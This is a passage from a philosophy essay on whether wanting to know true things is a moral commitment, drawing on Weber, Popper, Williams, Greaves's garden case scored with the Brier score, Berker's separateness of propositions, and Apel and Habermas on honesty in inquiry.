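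James's point weakens Clifford's rule, but morality can still affect how much evidence someone should demand. The shipowner should demand very strong evidence because other people will drown if he is wrong, which is a moral reason for setting *k* high. Anna would harm nobody by being wrong about the asteroid, so she can set *k* by how much she minds being wrong, which may not be a moral matter.

### Weber and Popper on what argument cannot prove

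In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture that Tribe (2018) dates to 1917, the German sociologist Max Weber agreed with Nietzsche that all science rests on presuppositions. Scientists assume the rules of logic and method, which Weber thought was fairly unproblematic. They also assume that their results are "worth being known", which no scientific work can prove. For example, no method in palaeontology can show whether it is worth finding out what killed the dinosaurs.

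Weber thought the question was pressing because scientists know that others will supersede their work within ten, twenty or fifty years. Plato's answer was that knowledge led to true being, and the naturalist Jan Swammerdam offered the anatomy of a louse as proof of God's providence. Weber believed that hardly anyone could still give such answers. He compared science with medicine, which rests on the assumption that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering, but does not address whether life is worth living.

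Weber claims less than Nietzsche. He says that people must accept or reject the presupposition according to their ultimate position towards life, which need not be a moral position. Science cannot prove the presupposition, but that does not rule out other kinds of argument. People can also do science without accepting the presupposition, just as they can play chess without believing that chess is important. Weber allows for this, because he says only that natural scientists must think knowledge worth having for its own sake if the search for it is to be a *vocation*.

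In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point about reason in general. Some rationalists say that people should accept nothing they cannot support by argument or experience. Popper objected that nobody can support this principle by argument or experience, so it rules itself out. He added that no argument will move people who have not already decided to take arguments seriously. He concluded that rationalists rely on an irrational faith in reason.

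Popper called the decision to adopt this faith a moral one because it affects how people treat each other. Settling disputes by argument requires listening to opponents, and people who give up on argument may resort to force. *Karl Popper on moral decision making* (2010) reproduces a passage in which he says that arguments cannot determine such a decision but can help with it by making people picture the consequences of each option concretely. He quotes the chaplain in George Bernard Shaw's *Saint Joan*, who demands that Joan burn and breaks down when he sees it happen.

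*Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013) reports that Popper's colleague William W. Bartley thought this left too much to faith, and that their discussions led to Popper's 1962 addendum against relativism. Bartley's own solution was to stop trying to justify rationalism and to hold it open to criticism, like everything else. Anna could likewise keep her goal until someone gives her a good objection. She would not need a leap of faith, but Ben could do the same with his comfort.

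The moral choice Popper recommends is different from adopting Anna's goal. Ben has made that choice, since he listens to arguments and changes his mind when he loses them, but he still doesn't want to hear about dinosaurs.

### Williams on why people need to value truth for itself

Bernard Williams takes up Nietzsche's question in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He imagines a small society whose members depend on one another for information, since each of them can sometimes see what the others can't. Someone up a tree, for example, may notice a lion before anyone on the ground does. To benefit from this, people need *accuracy*, the disposition to take trouble to get things right and to resist wishful thinking, and *sincerity*, the disposition to say what they believe.

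If the members valued these qualities only for their usefulness, they would drop them whenever doing so benefited them. The lookout would lie about the lion if he wanted the others out of the way, and since everyone would know this, nobody could rely on him. So the qualities serve the group well only if people value them for themselves. This suggests a reply to Nietzsche's fourth step. An individual's calculations may never support an unconditional commitment, but a group's needs can explain why its members stop calculating. Paul Horwich, whom Jenkins quotes, similarly suggests that society teaches a general concern for truth for its own sake because most truths are useful to somebody.

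Williams thinks that something that began as useful can also be valuable in itself, though learning of its origin often makes people suspect that it is only useful. On his account, a thing is valuable in itself if people need, or nearly need, to treat it that way and can do so coherently. They can do so coherently only if they can make sense of it in terms of other things they care about. Sincerity, for example, fits with what people think about trust, friendship and respect, so they can learn why they came to value it and go on valuing it as before.

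A normative realist will think Williams's conditions for intrinsic value are too easy to meet. A tribe at war may need its members to treat the tribe's honour as valuable in itself, and they may connect it with courage and loyalty, but Owen Wingrave could still doubt that it *is* valuable. The conditions are more persuasive if value depends on human attitudes. Williams also makes a stronger case for sincerity than for curiosity, and sincerity is plainly a moral matter, since people owe it to one another. The society needs accurate lookouts, and probably a few people who find things out for fun, but it doesn't need everyone to study fossils.

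### Which versions of the goal escape

Nietzsche had another argument that almost nobody really has truth as a fundamental value. He thought that people who claim to love truth avoid facing terrible truths, such as that everyone we love will die. Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, replies that we do believe these truths but keep them apart from our everyday plans, because we could hardly get on with our lives otherwise. He also denies that valuing truth for its own sake means putting it first. Friendship and beauty may be valuable for their own sake too, and a person who pursues truth so obsessively that she neglects her friends has made a mistake about value.

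Wanting truth for its own sake is therefore different from wanting it unconditionally, and Nietzsche's argument in *The Gay Science* is about people who want it unconditionally.

| What the person wants | Does Nietzsche's argument apply? |
|---|---|
| Truths that help her get other things | No, because prudence explains this |
| Answers to whatever she is curious about | No, because curiosity explains this and has its limits |
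| Truth for its own sake, alongside other things she values | No, because she would not pay any price for it |
| Truth at any price, as a consuming passion | Only if such a passion must be moral at bottom |
| Truth at any price, because nothing else matters as much | Partly, since she needs a premise about value, though perhaps not a moral one |
| Never to deceive herself, because it would be wrong | Yes, but she could succeed without inquiring |

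Anna belongs in the third row. If one of her children fell ill, she would leave the library without finishing the page. She would also owe it to the child to base her care on good evidence about the illness, whatever she thought about the value of truth.

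## What follows if knowing true things comes before every other goal?

Clara puts knowing true things before every other goal, so she would finish her page before going to help a sick child. This goal could harm the people around her, but it causes trouble even when nobody else's interests are at stake, because the best way to have accurate beliefs overall is sometimes to deny something she can plainly see.

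### Measuring accuracy

Philosophers who treat accuracy as the basic good of belief need a way to compare whole sets of credences. Many use the Brier score, which meteorologists also use to grade forecasts. It squares the distance between a person's credence in a claim and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Suppose Clara is 70% confident that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Her error is 0.3² = 0.09 if she is right and 0.7² = 0.49 if she is wrong. To score several beliefs together, we add or average the errors, and lower scores are better.

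Without the squaring, the score would reward exaggeration. Clara expects an unsquared error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she stays at 70%, but only 0.3 if she becomes completely certain. With squared errors, she expects 0.21 if she stays at 70% and 0.3 if she becomes certain. She expects any other credence to give a higher squared error than her own. Scoring rules with this feature are called strictly proper.

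### The children in the garden

All this assumes that Clara's beliefs do not affect what is true. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case in which a person's beliefs do affect it, and *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) examines that case in detail. Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten independently has a 1 − *x*/2 chance of coming out.

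Emily knows this, so she can set her credence that each of the ten people will come out equal to the chance that they will. When her credence in an event equals its chance *c*, her expected squared error is *c*(1 − *c*).

| Emily's credence in the child she sees | Chance that each of the others comes out | Error about the child she sees | Expected error about the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
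| 1 | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For any credence *x*, Emily's total error is (1 − *x*)² + 10 × (*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2), which simplifies to 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*². This rises from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, so her error is lowest if she is certain that the child in front of her is not there. With exactly four children in the summerhouse, the total would be 1 whatever she believed, and with fewer than four, she would do best to be certain that the child in front of her is there.

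If Clara were in Emily's place and wanted to be as accurate as possible, she should therefore deny what is evident. She probably couldn't do this at will, but her goal would give her a reason to find a hypnotist who could help. The problem remains if she wants knowledge and not just accuracy. If Clara knows how the children decide and that she is certain there is no child on the grass, she has excellent grounds for expecting all ten, so she would lose one piece of knowledge and gain ten.

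### Does the bribe really pay?

Joyce and Weatherson think Greaves scored too few claims. Emily's beliefs about the eleven children commit her to beliefs about every combination of them. One such belief concerns the claim that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child will either both be outside or both not be outside. If Emily trusts her eyes, she gives this claim a credence of one half. If she takes the bribe, she gives it 0, although it is true.

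There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which of the eleven children are outside. If Emily trusts her eyes, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 descriptions that include the child on the grass. She then gives the true description a credence of only 1/1,024, but she gives no false one more than that. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a false description and gives the true one no credence.

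| What we score | Error if she trusts her eyes | Error if she takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven separate claims, in total | 2.5 | 1 |
| The 2,048 complete descriptions, in total | About 1 | 2 |
| Every claim she can build from the eleven with "and", "or" and "not", on average | About 0.25 | 0.5 |

An average of 0.5 is the worst anyone can do on these claims while obeying the laws of probability, so on the fuller count Emily should refuse.

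Joyce and Weatherson defend the fuller count with an example about two weather forecasters. Ankita expects one short storm during the week and gives it a 75% chance of coming on Wednesday and a 25% chance on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score only the daily forecasts, Bojan's total error is 1 and Ankita's is 1.125, so he looks more accurate, although she was right that there would be a storm and he was wrong.

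This gives someone who wants the truth on every question a strong reason to count the combinations. The reason is weaker if Clara agrees with Goldman and Alston that only truths of interest are worth having. She might care which children are coming out but not at all about claims that join two of them with "if and only if".

Joyce and Weatherson also concede that accepting other bribes may improve accuracy. Suppose Ankita has a credence of 0.9 in one claim and 0.5 in another, both matching the chances. Someone offers to make the second claim true if she raises her credence in the first to 0.91. Her expected error on the two claims would fall from 0.34 to about 0.09, and it would still fall if combinations of the claims were counted too. Being slightly more confident than her evidence warrants seems much less bad than denying that there is a child on the grass. But a person who wanted accuracy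 above all would still have reason to depart from her evidence.

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, accept that taking Emily's bribe could be the best action for the sake of accuracy, but deny that this makes the resulting belief rational. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If his list has butter on it and he picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in her notes. Beliefs are like the detective's notes. They are good so far as they fit the world, whatever else they bring about, while actions are good so far as they make the world fit what we want. So Emily's *getting herself to believe* that there is no child could be a good action, but the belief would still be a bad one.

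This may save the theory that accuracy explains which beliefs are rational, but it doesn't help Clara. She is asking what to do, and on this account her goal can give her a reason to make herself irrational.

### Trading one belief for others

The same problem arises without mind-reading children. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, uses a case that goes back to Roderick Firth. A scientist who has thought hard about God and concluded that there is none needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. He is too bad a liar to fool its review board, but if he could make himself believe in God, he would get the money and use it to discover a great many truths. Berker expects most people to agree that the belief would still be unjustified.

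Berker concludes more generally that theories which judge beliefs by how well they promote true belief ignore the separateness of propositions. This parallels the complaint by critics of utilitarianism that it ignores the separateness of persons, because it allows us to harm one person whenever others gain enough. In Berker's view, whether a person is justified in believing one thing does not depend on how that belief would affect her accuracy about other things. He considers this more certain than the point about persons, since nearly everyone accepts *some* trade-offs between people.

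Joyce and Weatherson reject Berker's principle that nobody should make one belief less accurate for the sake of overall accuracy. Suppose Bojan has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and also 0.4 that it won't. Whether or not it rains, one credence will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, for an average squared error of 0.26. He should move both to 0.5, which would lower the average to 0.25, even though this will make one of his credences less accurate whatever the weather. Berker's principle would let him refuse. Berker could answer that a claim and its denial are hardly separate matters, and that Bojan should change his credences because they don't fit together. But Berker would then need to explain, without appealing to total accuracy, why beliefs should fit together.

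Berker is criticizing a theory of justified belief, and he points out that such a theory can apply even to people who do not have the goal of believing truths. Clara, who does have that goal, could agree that the scientist's belief would be unjustified and still think he should acquire it, much as a patient might accept a vaccine that will make her feel ill for a day. Wanting to know as much as possible can therefore conflict with wanting one's beliefs to be justified.

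Someone who dislikes this result could narrow the goal. When deciding whether to believe in God, the scientist would aim only at having the right belief about God. This rules out his original plan, but he might want the grant in order to investigate whether God exists. He would then accept a belief he considers false now in order to have a true one about the same question later. To exclude this too, he would have to aim only at being right *at this moment*. Berker objects that deliberation takes time. A person who thinks about a hard question for ten minutes wants to be right at the end of them, and an aim confined to the present gives her no reason to deliberate.

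A restriction to present beliefs still allows some bad trades. Berker imagines someone who has three equally plausible beliefs and learns that exactly one of them is false. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one −1, believing all three scores 1 and suspending judgement on them scores 0, yet she should suspend judgement until she can tell which is false. The Brier score handles this case better, because being certain of all three gives a total error of 1, while a credence of two thirds in each gives about 0.67.

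Narrowing the goal also makes it useless for choosing what to study. If Clara spends an evening on dinosaurs, she can't spend it on stars, so anyone planning what to study has to trade knowledge of one subject for knowledge of another.

Another reply is that truth calls for respect rather than maximisation. Sylvan calls this view Epistemic Kantianism in *An Epistemic Non-Consequentialism*. In *Truth Monism Without Teleology*, he suggests that what matters fundamentally is truth as a standard for belief, rather than the state of believing truly. A woman who respects promises wouldn't break her own merely because this would lead two other people to keep theirs. Similarly, if Emily respects the truth, she won't deny that there is a child on the grass in order to be right about ten others.

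This gives the right answer in the garden, but Ben can respect the truth without leaving his sofa, and Anna wants more than that. She could combine the two ideas by trying to learn as much as she can without ever believing against the evidence. The rule against believing against the evidence would then be a limit on her goal, not a way of reaching it.

### Rivals and experimental subjects

So far it has not mattered whether Clara wants to know true things herself or wants people in general to know them. The difference affects when she should lie, although neither goal rules out lying in itself. Suppose she and a rival both want to study a fossil that a museum will lend to whoever asks first. She could get it by telling him that a fire has destroyed it. If she cares only about her own knowledge, she has a reason to lie unless lying is likely to leave her knowing less in the long run. If she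 cares about everyone's knowledge, his false belief counts against lying, but she should still lie if she would learn and publish enough that he would have missed.

Someone who cared only about knowledge could object to cruelty only when it got in the way of knowledge. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Alabama to see how the disease develops without treatment. The doctors misled the men about their condition and went on withholding treatment after penicillin had become standard. Someone who cared only about knowledge could object that the study was poor science, or that such studies make people less willing to take part in research. She could not object to what the doctors did to the men, because their pain would not count and their deaths would count, at most, as the loss of people who knew things.

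### Does inquiry commit people to honesty?

Some philosophers would say that Clara has misunderstood what inquiry involves. C. S. Peirce held that truth is what investigators would agree on if they inquired for long enough. Since nobody lives that long, he thought reasonable inquirers must identify their own interests with those of an unlimited community. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas began instead with argument. They thought that anyone who argues seriously presupposes that everyone competent may join in and question any claim, and that nobody should win by force or deceit. Apel held that a person who rejects these norms in an argument contradicts herself.

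A simple version of the idea runs like this:

1. An inquirer wants beliefs that would survive all the evidence and all the objections.
2. Other people have evidence and objections that she lacks.
3. So she has reason to let them speak and to listen to them.
4. So she is committed to being honest with them, sharing what she finds, and tolerating those who disagree.

The first three steps are plausible and contain no moral premise. If Clara silences her critics, she may never hear what is wrong with her theory. But the fourth step doesn't follow, because a person can listen to others without telling them the truth. Clara could read everything her honest colleagues publish, take their objections seriously, and still give her rival a false measurement. Her own beliefs would be no less accurate, since she knows the measurement is false.

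Suppose Clara and her rival exchange reports. If a report is honest, the recipient gains 3 units of knowledge and the sender loses 1, perhaps because the recipient will get to the next fossil first. If it is false, neither gains or loses anything.

| | Her rival is honest | Her rival lies |
|---|---|---|
| Clara is honest | She gains 2 | She loses 1 |
| Clara lies | She gains 3 | She gains 0 |

Clara is better off by 1 if she lies, whatever her rival does. But if they will exchange reports many times, and he would discover the lie and stop helping her, she would gain 1 now and lose 2 on every later occasion. So she usually has a good reason to be honest, but not in their last exchange or when he would never find out.

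Toleration raises a similar problem. A ruler who wanted to know the truth could imprison his critics and visit them to hear their objections. He has some reason to leave them alone, because fear might make them tell him what he wanted to hear. That reason would disappear if he could protect the critics who were useful to him and persecute the rest.

Apel could reply that reasons are public. Even when Clara thinks alone, she treats a good argument as one that anybody could check, and so she already recognises other people as her equals in argument. That seems right, but recognising that her rival *could* check her measurement doesn't commit her to giving him the correct one. She also doesn't contradict herself in argument by lying to someone she isn't arguing with. Habermas himself accepted that rules people can't avoid in discussion don't obviously govern what they do outside it, and he thought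 that deriving moral norms from those rules required a further argument.

Peirce's appeal to the community would make free riding look worse, since a false measurement can mislead other investigators for years. But it also changes the goal. Clara wanted to know things, while a member of Peirce's community wants the truth to come out eventually, whether or not she is there to learn it. That goal gives a person more reason to be honest, but she would still have reason to lie if she were confident that the lie would help the community reach the truth. We could rule this out by saying that Clara should follow only rules she could accept if everybody followed them. Many people find this principle attractive, but it is about how to treat others and doesn't follow from wanting to know things.

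### One goal or several

Clara may have no other fundamental goals, in which case her sister's safety matters to her only so far as it affects what she can learn. Or she may also value her sister's safety for itself but put knowledge first. This makes little difference in practice, because there is nearly always something more to learn. Her concern for her sister would decide what she does only in the rare cases where neither choice offered her more knowledge than the other.

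Giving knowledge this kind of priority also leads to strange gambles. Compare three outcomes:

- Clara learns a new fact and her sister is safe.
- Clara learns nothing new and her sister is safe.
- Clara learns nothing new and her sister dies.

Suppose Clara can have the second outcome for certain or take a gamble between the first and the third. If she always puts knowledge first, she will gamble even if the chance of learning the fact is one in a million, because she cannot learn it otherwise. No probability of learning the fact would make the two options equally good to her, so she violates the continuity axiom of utility theory. Some philosophers think a reasonable person can violate this axiom, but few people would want a sister who violated it in this way.

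Anna avoids these results because knowledge is only one of the things she wants for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a value that nothing could outweigh from a *pro tanto* value, which counts in favour of something but can be outweighed by other considerations. Anna can treat knowledge as a *pro tanto* value. She can then think that what the doctors in Alabama learned was worth knowing, but that it came nowhere near justifying the study. Or she can go further and say that the way they learned it *undermined* its value, so nothing counted in favour of the study. The encyclopedia's example of undermining is a woman who becomes immune to every illness, so her annual check-ups no longer do her any good.

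The usual objection to having several fundamental goals is that there is no rule for weighing them against each other. Clara has the same problem, because she has to weigh having many answers against having good grounds for them, and both against understanding, as Anna did when she chose between the lectures, the papers and the dig.

Having other goals doesn't by itself give Anna any firm limits. If she weighs knowledge against other people's welfare, an important enough discovery could outweigh any harm to an experimental subject. Someone who thinks nobody should ever experiment on people without their consent needs a constraint rather than another goal. Like respect for truth, this constraint would limit a person's own actions, even if breaking it once would prevent two other researchers from breaking it.

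### Where moral limits come from

Whether such a constraint applies to Clara as well as to Anna depends on what makes moral claims true, if anything does.

| View | Where a limit on inquiry comes from | Does it apply to someone who values only knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Moral facts that hold whatever anyone's attitudes are | Yes, if there are such facts about inquiry |
| Value-relativism | The values of a person, group or culture | Yes relative to her neighbours' values, but not relative to her own |
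| Constructivism like Street's | The person's own standpoint | Only if it follows from something she already values |
| Kantian constructivism | What anyone is committed to in willing anything | Yes, if everyone is committed to valuing other people |

If moral realism is true, Clara's own goal gives her a reason to study ethics, because there are moral truths to know. She might discover that she ought not to deceive her rival. But she could know this and remain unmoved, like Railton's Knave, and realists disagree about whether she would still have a reason to be honest.

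A relativist can't say that Clara is mistaken by every standard. If she knows all the relevant facts and still doesn't accept the demand to be honest, Harman's condition implies that the demand doesn't apply to her. But it does apply to most scientists, who accept it. They can condemn her by their own values and refuse to work with her.

On Street's version of constructivism, the limits on Anna's inquiries come from what she already cares about, such as her children, her friends and strangers who might get hurt. These limits still fully bind Anna even though Clara doesn't share her concerns. Clara would be a coherent eccentric, with no reason to be honest or kind except when it helped her to learn. Korsgaard hopes to do better by showing that anyone who chooses rationally must value herself. To protect the rival and the experimental subjects, Korsgaard also has to show that Clara must value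 *them*, which is harder. Clara can agree that getting what she wants matters to her and still ask why she should care whether other people get what they want.

Other people can still stop the researcher. An ethics committee can reject a dangerous experiment because its members care about the subjects, without proving to her that she has a reason to care about them too.
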